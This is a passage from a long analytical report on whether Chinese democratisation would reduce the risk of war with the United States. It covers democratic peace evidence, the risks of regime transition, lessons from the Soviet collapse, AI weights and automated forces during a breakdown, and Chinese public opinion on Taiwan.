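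These are good reasons to expect a more cautious China, but they depend on more than elections. Pei was describing a liberal democracy, which requires more than an elected government. A country could hold fair elections for years before its parliament could see a war plan or refuse a general's budget. A national army might also press for war if its officers thought the national interest required it. The essential change is that elected ministers know what commanders are doing and can dismiss them, which was in doubt at Kargil.

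Even established democracies do not always use their checks on military action. President Obama joined the bombing of Libya in 2011 without a vote in Congress, and Rosato collected other cases in which democratic leaders acted quickly or in secret. Pei's argument is about what China might be like after a transition to democracy, and he thought conflict likely during a violent transition.

### What Chinese citizens told the pollsters

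Several of these mechanisms work only if the public in a democracy dislikes fighting other democracies. In a 2013 study, Michael Tomz and Jessica Weeks tested this in the United States and Britain. They described a country developing nuclear weapons, told some people it was a democracy and others that it was not, and asked whether they would support an attack on its nuclear sites. Both publics were clearly less willing to attack a democracy, mainly because they found it less threatening and thought attacking it was morally worse. They did not expect the attack to have worse consequences for their own country or to be less likely to succeed.

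In later work, Tomz and Weeks found that a country's respect for human rights mattered much more to Americans and Britons than whether it was a democracy. An elected Chinese government that continued to repress people in Xinjiang and Tibet might therefore gain little goodwill abroad.

Bell and Quek (2018), in *Authoritarian Public Opinion and the Democratic Peace*, ran a similar experiment in China. They described an imaginary country that was six months from its first nuclear bomb, had non-nuclear forces half as strong as China's and had refused every request to stop. They varied whether it was a democracy, whether it was an ally and whether it was a major trading partner, then asked whether the Chinese military should take part in an attack on the country's nuclear sites.

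| Description of the country | Support for an attack if true | Support if not true |
|---|---|---|
| It is a democracy | 32.9% | 38.8% |
| It is allied with China | 33.3% | 38.5% |
| It trades heavily with China | 35.6% | 36.1% |

Chinese respondents were about six percentage points less willing to attack a democracy than a non-democracy. An alliance had roughly the same effect, and trade made almost no difference. This is evidence against theories in which trade keeps the peace by changing public opinion, though trade could still reduce conflict through business lobbying or financial markets.

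Chinese people might mean something different by "democracy", so Bell and Quek looked separately at people with more exposure to the West, such as those who spoke a foreign language or had recently been abroad. The effect was similar or smaller in this group, but larger, at about 12 points, among people over 45. It also appeared among respondents who correctly recalled whether the country was a democracy, which suggests that confusion about the scenario did not cause it.

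This result is a problem for the simplest version of the theory, because if people under one-party rule are also reluctant to attack democracies, that reluctance alone cannot explain why democracies behave differently from autocracies. The difference must lie in whether leaders have to listen to the public. This is fairly good news for a democratising China, because its citizens would not need to change their attitudes before elections could have an effect. But that effect would depend entirely on institutions, which take the longest to build.

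A six-point gap changes the majority view only when opinion is almost evenly divided, and a third of the Chinese respondents still favoured attacking a democracy. Other surveys in China, in 2013 and 2015, found a gap of just under three points, which could have been due to chance. Respondents in those surveys cared considerably more about whether the United Nations had approved the attack than about whether the target was a democracy.

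The scenario resembles a preventive war over AI, since respondents consider whether to strike before a rival gains a dangerous technology. But the rival is weak and unnamed. Nobody asked the respondents about attacking the United States, which many Chinese people have learned to see more as a hostile power than as a democracy.

### The small number of great powers

Most of the thousands of pairs of states in the statistics, such as Botswana and Uruguay, had neither the means nor a reason to fight each other, so they provide little information about two countries competing to be the strongest in the world.

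David Spiro argued in 1994 that wars are so rare that the absence of wars between democracies could often be luck. Luck is hardest to rule out for great powers, because so few were democracies. Before the Second World War, the main ones were Britain, France and the United States, which make three pairs. If, for illustration, any pair of great powers had a 1% chance of war each year, whatever their governments, these three pairs would still have had about a 16% chance of avoiding war with each other from 1880 to 1940. A growing fear of Germany may also have kept them at peace, as may their alliance, nuclear weapons and a common enemy after 1945.

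The United States and a democratic China would have no such enemy and no alliance. The closest precedent is probably the United States peacefully overtaking Britain as the leading power, but that is only one case. It would therefore be rash to assume that the general pattern would apply at full strength to Washington and Beijing. It would also be wrong to ignore the pattern, since it holds across long periods and the rival explanations account for only part of it. If both countries were established democracies, it seems reasonable to guess that the yearly risk of war would be between a half and nine-tenths lower. This range is a judgement, because no dataset contains enough similar pairs to measure the effect.

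### Whether the United States would still qualify

The democratic peace requires both countries to be democracies, and the United States' status as one has become less certain. Nord and colleagues lowered the country's liberal democracy score from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025. Its world rank fell from 20th to 51st in 2025 alone.

The mechanisms depend on different institutions, and these have not all weakened equally in the United States. The score for Congress's ability to constrain the president fell in one year from 0.86 to 0.61, its lowest level in more than a century. The score for free expression fell from 0.94 in 2023 to 0.73 in 2025. The courts' score fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, and the scores for elections did not fall. On these figures, American voters could still punish a president for a disastrous war, but Congress had become much less likely to stop him from starting one.

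V-Dem reassesses elections only in years when they take place, so its 2025 election scores were still based on the 2024 vote. Nord and colleagues therefore called the November 2026 midterms decisive. The Republicans lost heavily. McFaul (2026) concluded in *Democracy in America Bent but Did Not Break* that any further attempt by President Trump to undermine democratic institutions would fail. Langfitt (2026) reported for NPR, in *American democracy was a big winner in the midterms*, that political scientists counted American democracy among the winners.

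Brechenmacher is more cautious, and her argument fits the V-Dem scores better. The vote showed that elections still work, but it did not restore the other checks. Trump had dismissed 17 inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing in government departments, and the Department of Justice had become heavily politicised. She adds that elsewhere a change of power at the polls has rarely been enough alone to repair a damaged democracy. Freedom House's *US Democracy Tracker* (2026), which covers July to mid-October, rates only one of eight areas as stable and places government accountability and the media in its most serious category.

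Some researchers who study the democratic peace may already have to stop counting the United States as a democracy. *American Democracy Reaches 50-Year Low* (2026), a short news summary, reports that the Polity project, whose scale is one of the standard measures in this research, described the country in October 2025 as "no longer a democracy". That judgement predates the midterms and is harsher than V-Dem's, which still classes the United States as an electoral democracy.

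American behaviour towards other democracies has also changed. In January 2025, shortly before he returned to office, Trump declined to rule out using military force to gain control of Greenland. The island belongs to Denmark, an American ally and one of V-Dem's three highest-scoring countries. No war followed, but shared norms are supposed to make such a threat unthinkable.

Forecasters became less worried about American democracy even before the midterms. Astral Codex Ten describes a Metaculus index of 153 questions about threats to it, such as whether a party will keep an opponent off the ballot in a state election. The forecast for the index in 2027–28 peaked at 47% in late 2025 and then fell to 39%. The index covers many possible abuses, most of them well short of dictatorship, so these figures are not the chance that American democracy will end. On a more direct question, Metaculus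 users in October 2025 gave a 25% chance that the United States would not be a democracy by 2030. The midterms are a reason to lower that figure somewhat.

Suppose, for illustration, that the United States has an 80% chance of being an established democracy in 2035, whatever happens in China. Combined with the 7% chance that China will have democratised by then, this gives a less than 6% chance that both countries will be democracies. The chance that both will be established democracies is lower still, because a new Chinese democracy would need years to become established. If China democratised but the United States stopped being a democracy, the two would still be a mixed pair, the combination with the worst record.

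## The risk of war while a regime is changing

To become an established democracy, China would first have to go through a transition, when the old rules had broken down and new ones had not yet settled. Some political scientists think countries are more likely to go to war during such transitions than before or after them. If they are right, democratisation would raise the risk of war before lowering it, and the period of higher risk might coincide with the arrival of advanced AI.

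### Why half-open politics might lead to war

Edward Mansfield and Jack Snyder made the best-known version of this argument. In the 1990s President Bill Clinton had said that supporting democracy abroad would help prevent wars. Mansfield and Snyder (2002), in *Democratic Transitions, Institutional Strength, and War*, agreed that a world of mature democracies would probably be more peaceful, but thought Clinton had overlooked the danger of the transition. They argue that the danger comes when masses of people enter politics before the country has parties, courts, a legislature and news media strong enough to manage political competition. Countries that move quickly to full democracy run much less risk.

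Generals, police chiefs, owners of protected industries and others who did well under the old regime stand to lose their budgets and privileges, but they still have money, influence over the media and sometimes troops. They now also need public support, and nationalism can win it without making them answer to voters. They can claim to speak for the whole people and accuse their opponents of helping a foreign enemy. New politicians also have reason to appeal to nationalism, because their parties are too young to have loyal supporters.

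Political rivals then compete to appear more nationalist, as they did in Germany before 1914. Germans elected a parliament, but the Kaiser chose the ministers. Landowners backed the battle fleet that industrialists wanted, and industrialists backed high tariffs on imported food in return. The government defended its policies by warning that enemies surrounded the country. Middle-class groups such as the Navy League replied that, if so, the government was far too timid. To win back nationalist support, the government provoked crises with France over Morocco in 1905 and 1911, but these drew Germany's foreign rivals closer together.

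Weak central control adds to these dangers, because a foreign government that cannot tell who is in charge has little reason to believe promises or threats. In July 1914, for example, the Austrian chief of staff asked whether the chancellor or the German chief of staff ruled in Berlin. Weak control also worsens the commitment problem, since even a sincere leader may lose office before a promise falls due.

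Mansfield and Snyder find a more recent example in Turkey's invasion of Cyprus in 1974, a year after the return of elections. Social democrats and Islamists had formed a coalition but agreed on little except a firm line on Cyprus, and the army distrusted both. When Greek nationalists overthrew the Cypriot government, each party feared that hesitating would hand power to the other or to the generals. Mansfield and Snyder admit that Turkey might have invaded under another kind of government too. Greece's military rulers had helped bring on the crisis. They faced a possible return to democracy, and the hardliners among them pressed for union with Cyprus to justify staying in power. Hardliners in the CCP could likewise provoke a crisis abroad to stop a reform that had barely begun.

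### What the data show

To test the theory, Mansfield and Snyder combined data on governments and wars from 1816 to 1992. They sorted countries into autocracies, democracies and mixed regimes, then looked at how each had changed over five years and whether it entered a war the next year. They defined an incomplete transition as a move from autocracy to a mixed regime. They also used a 0-to-10 index of how firmly the central government held authority.

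Incomplete transitions raised the risk of war only where central authority was weak. The last column of this table is calculated from the published coefficients, which imply that an incomplete transition multiplies the odds of war by e^(2.683 − 0.515*c*), where *c* is the score for central authority.

| Central authority | Yearly chance of entering a war after an incomplete transition | Odds compared with no regime change |
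|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.3% | 5.2 times |
| 3 | 7.1% | 3.1 times |
| 4 | 4.4% | 1.9 times |
| 5 | 2.7% | 1.1 times |
| 6 | 1.6% | 0.7 times |
| 7 | 1.0% | 0.4 times |

The average score in the sample was 5.6, so an incomplete transition did not raise the risk of war for a country with average central authority. The percentages do not indicate the chance of a war between China and the United States, because they cover every foreign or colonial war that a smaller power might have entered. Major powers were three to four times as likely to go to war as other states, whether or not they were changing regime.

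Transitions that ended in full democracy had no clear effect on this measure. Mansfield and Snyder also found that democratising states tended to start their wars, which counts against the idea that neighbours attack them while they are weak. The effect of an incomplete transition hardly changed when Mansfield and Snyder allowed for the possibility that mixed regimes are warlike whether or not they are in transition.

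China's central government is strong today, but that may not make war less likely while its regime is changing. The index of government strength gives a higher score when few people can restrain the leader, so it partly measures how dictatorial a government is. The forecast depends on the score just before a possible war, and by then the party that held the system together might be gone. The theory also concerns the strength of parties, courts and a free press, which China has had little chance to develop.

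### The dispute over the evidence

Narang and Nelson (2009), in *Who Are These Belligerent Democratizers?*, re-examined the data and found very few cases in which a country with weak institutions took part in a war during an incomplete transition to democracy. The statistical link between incomplete democratisation and war depended entirely on the break-up of the Ottoman Empire before the First World War.

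That is a serious problem for a general theory, and the Ottoman case does not fit the mechanism very well either. Army officers forced the sultan to restore the constitution in 1908, Italy attacked in 1911 to seize Libya, and a group of Balkan states attacked the next year. The empire was weak and its neighbours took advantage, which is the explanation Mansfield and Snyder thought they had ruled out. The case is still a worrying precedent for China, because the Ottoman Empire was also a large state with restless border regions and neighbours who claimed some of its land.

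In their reply, *Pathways to War in Democratic Transitions* (2009), Mansfield and Snyder maintained that rising participation and weak institutions give both old and new elites a motive and an opportunity to stir up nationalism, which they said raises the risk of civil war as well as war between states. Wars are so rare that a shortage of cases cannot disprove the theory. Still, the burden of proof lies with people who claim a large effect, and a plausible mechanism cannot make up for the missing cases.

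Later work has mostly weakened the claim. Bernhard, Örsün and Bayer (2017), in *Democratization in Conflict Research*, measured regime change in seven ways. The usual measures of democracy agree closely on which countries are democratic, but much less on when a country changed. The results therefore varied widely by measure and gave no consistent evidence that democratisation affects conflict. Pairs of democracies had less conflict on every measure. Moves towards autocracy were more reliably linked to conflict than earlier researchers had recognised, so a failed transition may be more dangerous than the opening before it.

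Bogaards (2023), in *Refreshing Our Memory of a Classic*, lists further studies on both sides. Denison and Wiegand found no significant link between incomplete democratisation and the use of military force in territorial disputes, and argued that leaders of new democracies have strong reasons to settle such disputes peacefully. Babayev and Mahmudov, by contrast, saw such a link in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. In their account, Armenia's new democratic government turned to nationalism in its struggle with the old elite, and "outraged" Azerbaijanis responded by attacking. The example is weak because Azerbaijan, which started the war, was a settled dictatorship.

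The evidence is stronger for civil war than for war between states. *Elections and Ethnic Civil War*, by Cederman, Gleditsch and Hug, found that ethnic civil wars are more likely after competitive elections, especially a country's first and second. Matthias Basedau reviewed 66 statistical studies and concluded that mixed regimes are more prone to internal conflict, while lasting liberal democracies tend to be peaceful. A Chinese transition could therefore bring fighting in Xinjiang or Tibet even if the government wanted peace abroad. Both regions border India, and Xinjiang also borders Russia and several Central Asian states, so refugees, weapons and foreign volunteers crossing these borders could turn a local war into an international one.

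It seems reasonable to expect little or no extra risk of war if the Chinese state holds together, and perhaps two to five times the usual risk if it doesn't. The upper figure is based on very few cases.

### Four ways one-party rule could end

The way China changed would affect how many of Mansfield and Snyder's three conditions for war were present. This table gives a judgement of each path.

| Path | Threatened elites | Nationalist bidding | Weak central control |
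|---|---|---|---|
| Reform led by the party | Some, though many keep their posts | Grows as elections approach | Unlikely at first |
| Bargain with an opposition | Fewer, if the deal protects them | Moderate | Possible |
| Split or coup | Many, and some command troops | Strong | Likely |
| Collapse | Many, but scattered | Strong, especially in border regions | Almost certain |

Reform led by the party is probably the safest path, because the same officials would run the army and the foreign ministry throughout. Taiwan's Kuomintang kept power through the first free elections, so its supporters had less reason to sabotage them. Even so, Taiwan's transition set off an international crisis because China objected to it. In 1995 and 1996 the PLA fired missiles into waters near the island, partly to influence its first direct presidential election, and the United States sent two aircraft carrier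 groups to the area.

A bargain with an opposition can explicitly protect the old elite. At the 1989 Round Table talks, Poland's communists agreed to partly free elections that reserved most seats in the lower house for them and their allies. They lost nearly every contested seat, but a communist general still became president, and communists ran the defence and interior ministries in the first government led by a non-communist. These terms offended many Poles but gave the army little reason to resist. China has no counterpart to Solidarity, the trade union that negotiated for the opposition, and the CCP has worked since 1989 to prevent one. A bargain is therefore the least likely of the four paths, unless the party has already begun to lose control.

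In a split or coup, threatened elites have weapons. Each faction would need the army's support and would have a reason to accuse the other of weakness towards Japan, Taiwan or the United States. Foreign governments would not know whose orders counted. But a coup can also end a war. Portuguese officers overthrew their dictatorship in 1974 largely because they were tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa, and Portugal soon withdrew. If PLA officers removed a leader who was losing a war over Taiwan, they might well want a ceasefire.

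When a regime collapses, every condition for war is present, but what remains of the old elite may be too weak and scattered to start a large one. The worst outcome was in Yugoslavia, where Slobodan Milošević, a communist party boss in Serbia, stayed in power after communism ended by becoming a nationalist, and then helped to break up the country in a series of wars. The Soviet Union's collapse was far less violent than many people had feared, even though the country had tens of thousands of nuclear weapons.

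### What happened to the Soviet arsenal

In August 1991 a group of senior Soviet officials, including the defence minister and the head of the KGB, tried to stop Mikhail Gorbachev's reforms. They held him at his holiday home in Crimea and cut his communications, so for about three days he had no control over the briefcase that linked him to the nuclear forces. The coup failed after crowds defended the Russian parliament and elite troops declined to storm it, and the Soviet Union broke up by the end of the year.

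When the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear weapons were spread across several new countries. Russian officers moved the smaller battlefield weapons back to Russia by mid-1992, but long-range missiles and bombers remained in Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Ukraine alone had more warheads on its soil than Britain, France and China combined, though Moscow still controlled the launch codes. All three countries had given up their warheads by the end of 1996. In return, they received money, fuel for nuclear power stations and security assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain.

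The people and materials were harder to track. Weapons scientists' pay in closed cities lost most of its value or arrived months late. In 1992 Russian security officers at a Moscow airport stopped a group of missile specialists who were on their way to jobs in North Korea. That year, police also caught an engineer from a factory near Moscow who had smuggled out about 1.5 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, a little at a time, hoping to sell it.

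The American senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar persuaded Congress in late 1991 to let the Pentagon spend up to $400 million of its own budget on the problem. The Nunn-Lugar programme led to two decades of cooperation. It paid for safer transport and storage of warheads, and for cutting up missiles, bombers and submarines. The United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia also set up a centre in Moscow that paid weapons scientists to do civilian research. In 1994 an American team flew about 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium out of Kazakhstan from a poorly guarded warehouse.

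The programme depended on a working chain of command and a government that wanted American help, and a collapsing China might lack both. Most of the Soviet nuclear forces went on obeying officers in Moscow. Even Boris Yeltsin's government, though friendly to Washington, never opened the Russian army's biological laboratories to foreign inspectors, and Russia under Vladimir Putin ended most of the remaining cooperation in the mid-2010s.

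Russia and the United States did not go to war during these years, and their relations were better than they had been for decades. This counts against any simple claim that a transition in a nuclear power leads to great-power war. The fighting took place within and between the new states, in Nagorno-Karabakh, Moldova, Georgia, Tajikistan and Chechnya.

### How Russia's democracy failed

Russians elected Yeltsin president in June 1991, before they had working parties or independent courts. He freed most prices in January 1992, and inflation wiped out people's savings. Parliament fought him over the economy and who held power. He dissolved parliament illegally, its supporters took up arms, and in October 1993 he ordered tanks to shell the parliament building. A new constitution then gave the president sweeping powers.

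Russian politicians soon began competing for nationalist support. The party of Vladimir Zhirinovsky, an extreme nationalist who talked of restoring the empire, came first in the party vote in December 1993. Yeltsin's foreign policy became more assertive, and in December 1994 he sent the army into Chechnya, partly because advisers expected a quick victory to restore his popularity. The war was a disaster. Rich businessmen who had acquired state companies cheaply used their television channels to help Yeltsin win re-election in 1996. Putin became prime minister in 1999 and built his popularity on a second war in Chechnya. As president he brought national television under control, jailed the country's richest man and ended direct elections for regional governors.

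This history fits much of Mansfield and Snyder's mechanism, but the timing of Russia's wars fits less well. Russia invaded Georgia in 2008, seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Putin had suppressed competitive politics by then, so he wasn't trying to outbid rivals in a free election. The disputes came from the Soviet collapse, which had left millions of Russians outside Russia and many officials resentful of lost territory. The greater danger came from a failed transition, which left a dictator with old grievances and a nuclear arsenal. Bernhard and his colleagues' finding about moves towards autocracy is consistent with this.

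### How AI would change the problem

If the Chinese regime collapsed, its weapons would in some respects be easier to secure than the Soviet Union's were. China has hundreds of nuclear warheads where the Soviet Union had tens of thousands, and it has no constituent republics that would inherit some of them on becoming independent. But its AI systems would also need to be secured, and the Nunn-Lugar program, through which the United States helped secure and dismantle Soviet weapons, is only a partial guide to doing that.

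The most valuable part of an AI model is its weights, the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. American teams could count warheads and weigh uranium, but nobody can prove that a file has not been copied. Buying back stolen weights would not help, because the seller could keep a copy, so the weights would have to be secured before a crisis. The damage would be limited if the stolen models were out of date, and several Chinese companies already publish the weights of many of their models. Losing unpublished systems would be serious, especially any that the PLA had trained for cyberattacks or war planning.

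Soviet missile designers had few legal employers outside Russia, so poverty might drive them to work for dangerous governments. Chinese AI researchers would pose a different problem, because most could find well-paid jobs in America, Europe or Singapore. If the best of them moved to American companies, the United States would pull further ahead in AI just as a new Chinese government was trying to establish itself. Chinese generals could then argue that China was losing the race for good and had to act while it could.

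Data centres are easier to guard than files because they are large and cannot move. They also need constant electricity and skilled staff, so a faction that captured one might not be able to run it for long. China's national plan puts major clusters in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, far from the coast. Most people in all four are Han Chinese, which makes secession unlikely, but a governor or general who controlled a cluster could bargain with it. If an extreme faction seized the centre that ran the country's most advanced model, an American president might consider destroying it. Other Chinese factions could easily mistake the strike for the start of an invasion.

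Automated forces are the most troubling case. If the regime split, two factions might both hold the passwords to the same drone fleet. Drones and uncrewed ships might also keep patrolling under orders from a government that no longer existed. After a collision or an exchange of fire, American commanders would not know whether someone in Beijing had ordered an attack, a rebel unit had acted alone or an error in an automated system had caused it.

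Russia's transition included a false alarm of this kind. In January 1995 Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket off northern Norway. Norway had told Moscow in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, who feared it might be a missile from an American submarine. Yeltsin opened his nuclear briefcase, the first time a Russian leader is known to have done so because of an alert. He and his officers had a few minutes to watch the rocket fly away from Russia. An automated defence system might leave less time to check an alert, and more messages would get lost in a divided government.

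Engineers could reduce this danger by designing autonomous weapons to return to base unless headquarters regularly renews their orders. Commanders may resist, because an enemy could then send the weapons home by jamming their communications. The American and Chinese governments could still agree in advance whom to call in an emergency. In late October 2020, days before the US presidential election, American intelligence suggested that Chinese officials feared an attack. General Mark Milley, the highest-ranking American officer, telephoned his Chinese counterpart to reassure him, and called again in January 2021 after the riot at the US Capitol. But after Xi's purges of the high command, an American general might not know whom to call during a crisis in Beijing.

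### Pressure from outside

People who expect great benefits from Chinese democracy may want to hasten it, but the record of foreign-imposed regime change offers little support for doing so. West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after 1945, but both had surrendered completely, had some earlier experience of elections and accepted long occupations. In Iraq, the American occupation authorities dissolved the army in May 2003, leaving hundreds of thousands of trained men without jobs, and many of them joined the insurgency. The Taliban retook Afghanistan after twenty years of war. Alexander Downes and Jonathan Monten concluded in *Forced to Be Free?* (2013) that such interventions rarely produce democracy. The exceptions were mostly in countries where conditions already favoured democracy and the intervening state built new institutions as well as replacing the leader.

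Nobody can occupy a nuclear-armed country of 1.4 billion people, so outside pressure on China would have to take other forms. The most detailed public plan is *China after Communism* (2025), edited by Miles Yu for the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington. Yu, who advised Secretary of State Mike Pompeo on China in the first Trump administration, writes that a sudden collapse of the regime is "not entirely unthinkable" and that policymakers should prepare for one.

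Much of the collection concerns what to do after a collapse, but one anonymous author also wants American agencies to begin work long before it. They would spread messages that separate the party from the state, the army and the people, and covertly sow distrust between the party and the PLA, intensifying the campaign as a collapse came closer. After the collapse, about 20 special operations troops would go to each of five Chinese cities to help a provisional government guard its borders, deliver aid and secure nuclear weapons. As a last resort, American forces based outside China would enter to make the weapons safe. In another chapter, Ryan Clarke argues for destroying laboratories that he believes belong to a biological weapons programme.

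Parts of this plan resemble Nunn-Lugar, and preparing for loose weapons is sensible. The anonymous author also understands that a large American presence could discredit a new government, and would even offer a job to Wang Huning, the party's chief theorist. But the author assumes that a provisional cabinet, with a military commission under its authority, would quickly form from the remains of the old system. The nuclear danger would be modest if that happened, but otherwise American troops might have to choose between armed factions that each claimed to be the government.

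Other proposals could create the threatened elites that Mansfield and Snyder worry about. Rick Fisher would disband the units associated with political repression, and Clarke would repudiate debts he considers illegitimate and sell off state assets. In Iraq, some dismissed soldiers joined the insurgency, and Russia's hurried privatisation helped to discredit democracy. Another chapter recommends a South African-style truth and reconciliation commission, which would be less threatening if it offered amnesty to people who confessed. Officials who expect to keep their freedom and pensions have less reason to fight.

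A think tank wrote the plan, and it does not commit the American government to anything. Chinese leaders may still take it as evidence of what Washington wants, particularly since American forces seized Venezuela's president in January 2026. A government that fears overthrow might crack down before moderates can organise, or treat arms inspectors and AI safety researchers as spies. If its commanders feared that American special forces would try to seize its nuclear weapons, they might also disperse the weapons and let junior officers launch them. That would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely during the crisis the plan is meant to manage.

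Such a government would also be reluctant to give up any weapon that might protect it. Muammar Gaddafi abandoned Libya's nuclear programme in 2003, and eight years later NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their nuclear weapons. If Chinese leaders saw advanced AI as their protection against regime change, they would be equally unwilling to limit it.

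Foreign governments need not stop criticising repression or helping Chinese exiles because of these risks, but the risks do suggest keeping such support separate from threats to the leaders' survival and from plans to put troops on Chinese soil.

### When the benefits would outweigh the risk

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows how long a Chinese democracy might have to last before it made war less likely overall. Suppose the risk of war between China and the United States is 0.5% a year under the present regime, 1% a year during an eight-year transition and 0.1% a year afterwards. The transition adds half a percentage point of risk a year, or four points in total. Each later year removes 0.4 points, so it would take ten years of established democracy to offset the added risk, which would be in 2045 if the transition began in 2027.

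If half of all transitions fail and the risk then returns to 0.5%, the annual risk is on average only 0.2 percentage points lower, and the break-even point comes after twenty years. Each row of the table below changes one of the original assumptions.

| Changed assumption | Points added by the transition | Average points saved per later year | Years after the transition to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
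| None | 4 | 0.4 | 10 |
| Democracy only halves the present risk | 4 | 0.25 | 16 |
| Half of transitions fail, and the risk returns to 0.5% | 4 | 0.2 | 20 |
| Half of transitions fail, and the risk settles at 0.7% | 4 | 0.1 | 40 |
| The risk during the transition is 0.6% a year | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2 |
| The risk during the transition is 2% a year | 12 | 0.4 | 30 |

The two rows on failed transitions show why Russia matters so much. Attempting a transition still reduces the overall risk of war within a generation if failure only restores the old level of danger, but the reduction takes twice as long if failure leaves a more aggressive dictatorship in half of all cases.

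The researchers' dispute mainly affects estimates of the risk during the transition. If Narang and Nelson are right that the link between democratisation and war depends on the case of one old empire, a risk of 0.6% or less is plausible, and democracy would make war less likely almost at once. A risk of 2% would be plausible if China broke up and its armed forces split. Party-led reform is much less likely than a collapse to lead to that, so how China democratises may matter more than how soon it starts.

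The present risk of war matters just as much. If the AI race had already raised it to 1% a year, the eight-year transition would add no risk, and every year of established democracy after that would reduce it. People who think the current rivalry is very dangerous therefore have more reason to welcome an early transition, even a messy one, than people who think nuclear deterrence is working well.

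## What Chinese voters might want on Taiwan

A war between China and the United States is more likely to start over Taiwan than over anything else, so how much a Chinese democracy would reduce the risk of war depends heavily on what voters would push their government to do there. Those voters would have grown up learning that the island is Chinese. Polls give some idea of their views, but pollsters in China work within limits. The most regular recent poll avoids domestic policy (The Star, *Mainland Chinese see Taiwan positively, won’t retreat from US trade war*, 2026), so its pollsters cannot ask how Taiwan would affect anyone's vote.

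### Support for war and for waiting

Liu and Li (2023), in *Assessing Public Support for (Non-)Peaceful Unification with Taiwan*, found only a slim majority willing to take the island by force. In late 2020 and early 2021 they showed about 2,000 Chinese internet users five policies and asked about each one separately. The Bangkok Post reported these levels of support:

| Policy towards Taiwan | Support |
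|---|---|
| Launch a full-scale war to take the island | 55% |
| Attack its outskirts to force it to accept unification | 58% |
| Impose economic sanctions | 57% |
| Keep things as they are while China grows stronger, until unification | 55% |
| Keep separate political systems, with unification not necessarily the aim | 22% |

A third of respondents opposed a full-scale war, and only 1% accepted war while rejecting every milder policy. *What We Know About Public Opinion in China* (Truex, 2025) reports that 31% accepted only aggressive policies and 17% only peaceful ones. The other half accepted some of each, so an elected government might win their support whether it chose to fight or to wait.

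The main obstacle to a settlement is that 71% of respondents rejected permanent separation (last row of the table). Liu and Li avoided the word "independence", which is taboo in China, and thought real support for separation might be higher than 22%.

Results also depend on who answers and what the pollster asks. Taiwan Insight's *Support for Armed Unification with Taiwan among Chinese Urbanites* (2021) mentions a 2013 survey in which 6% supported using force and a 2016 online poll in which 85.1% did. The 2013 figure may count only people who wanted to use force as soon as possible, and the 2016 figure probably came from an unrepresentative group of volunteers.

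### Whether nationalism is rising

Alastair Iain Johnston of Harvard found that a survey of Beijing residents going back to 1998 did not fit commentators' frequent claim that growing nationalism is forcing Beijing to act tough. ChinaFile's *Surprise Findings* reported that young people were becoming less nationalistic. Johnston also pointed out that most research had no baseline for measuring growth in nationalism.

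In 2019 Jessica Chen Weiss compared Chinese attitudes to foreign policy across five surveys and found them more hawkish than dovish. Younger people were perhaps no more nationalist than their elders but seemed more hawkish, and internet users and elites were more hawkish still. Her results are compatible with Johnston's, since someone can feel less superior to foreigners and still want a bigger navy. But Liu and Li found that older people were more willing to attack Taiwan, so it would be unwise to expect a new generation to make voters either more or less hawkish on Taiwan.

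### The polls of 2025 and 2026

The newest figures come from China Pulse, a poll by Emory University and the Carter Center, an American nonprofit. In *Chinese Public Ambivalent on Use of Force Against Taiwan*, Zeller, Sexton and Liu (2026) asked people how far they agreed that Taiwan "should not be unified by military force under any circumstances". Respondents came from a survey company's panel, with quotas for age, sex and region.

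| Dates of the survey | People surveyed | Opposed force | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to August 2025 | 1,428 | 51% | 29% |
| October 2025 to January 2026 | 2,506 | 38% | 45% to 47% |
| April to June 2026, before President Trump's visit to Beijing | about 2,500 in the whole survey | 32% | |
| April to June 2026, after the visit | | 40% | |

Zeller and colleagues give two figures for disagreement in the second survey, 45% and 47%. The second survey's wording mentioned a neutral answer, which the first survey's did not, and this may have led fewer people to agree. It does not easily explain why disagreement also rose. The Economist's *Public opinion in China is hardening on America and Taiwan* suggested other causes, including a large American arms deal with Taiwan and remarks by Japan's prime minister.

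The 2026 figures come from *台灣正式宣布獨立？* (張, 2026), an article on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk. It links the rise in opposition after Trump's visit to his decision to delay a $14 billion arms sale to Taiwan, which he called a good bargaining chip. Different people answered before and after the visit, so some of the change may reflect who happened to respond. Still, an eight-point shift around one summit suggests that many people do not hold their views on war very firmly.

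Disagreeing with the statement also doesn't necessarily mean wanting a war. Someone who would accept force only if Taiwan declared independence would still have to disagree, because the statement rules out force "under any circumstances". When the pollsters asked about a declaration of independence in spring 2026, 77% supported attacking Kinmen and Matsu, small islands that Taiwan governs just off the Chinese coast, 59% supported a blockade and 56% supported economic sanctions. Only about a quarter supported a full-scale attack, down from 32% the previous winter, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *调查：台若独立多数大陆民众支持有限军事行动* (2026).

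Peaceful measures had much more support. In the same survey, 83% supported more cultural exchange with Taiwan, 82% more trade and 66% official talks. These figures appear in *外媒对美智库民调的个别报道是在误导台湾社会* (2026), a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times (环球时报). The commentary warns Taiwanese readers not to confuse a wish for peace with tolerance of independence.

Two polls that used other methods also found a preference for peace. In 2025 the polling firm NORC telephoned 1,002 randomly chosen people across mainland China. Brookings' *Chinese citizens’ affection for Taiwanese may reduce risk of cross-Strait conflict* reports that 91% called the Taiwanese people friends of China and 57% saw a war with the United States over Taiwan as a major threat. The pollsters didn't ask about using force because they considered it too sensitive. Their question about the Taiwanese also used the word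 "compatriots", which probably encouraged warm answers.

The other poll, the Chinese Citizens' Global Perception Survey, asked people to rate possible solutions from 1 to 7. The survey's lead researcher, Reza Hasmath, reports in The Diplomat's *China's Taiwan Dilemma* (2025) that 46% gave direct talks with Taiwan a 5 or 6. Talks that included the United States were unpopular, and 27% gave them the lowest score. Hasmath thinks enthusiasm for force is waning, but the evidence is thin, since 15% gave a military solution the top score in both 2024 and 2025.

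### How censorship distorts the answers

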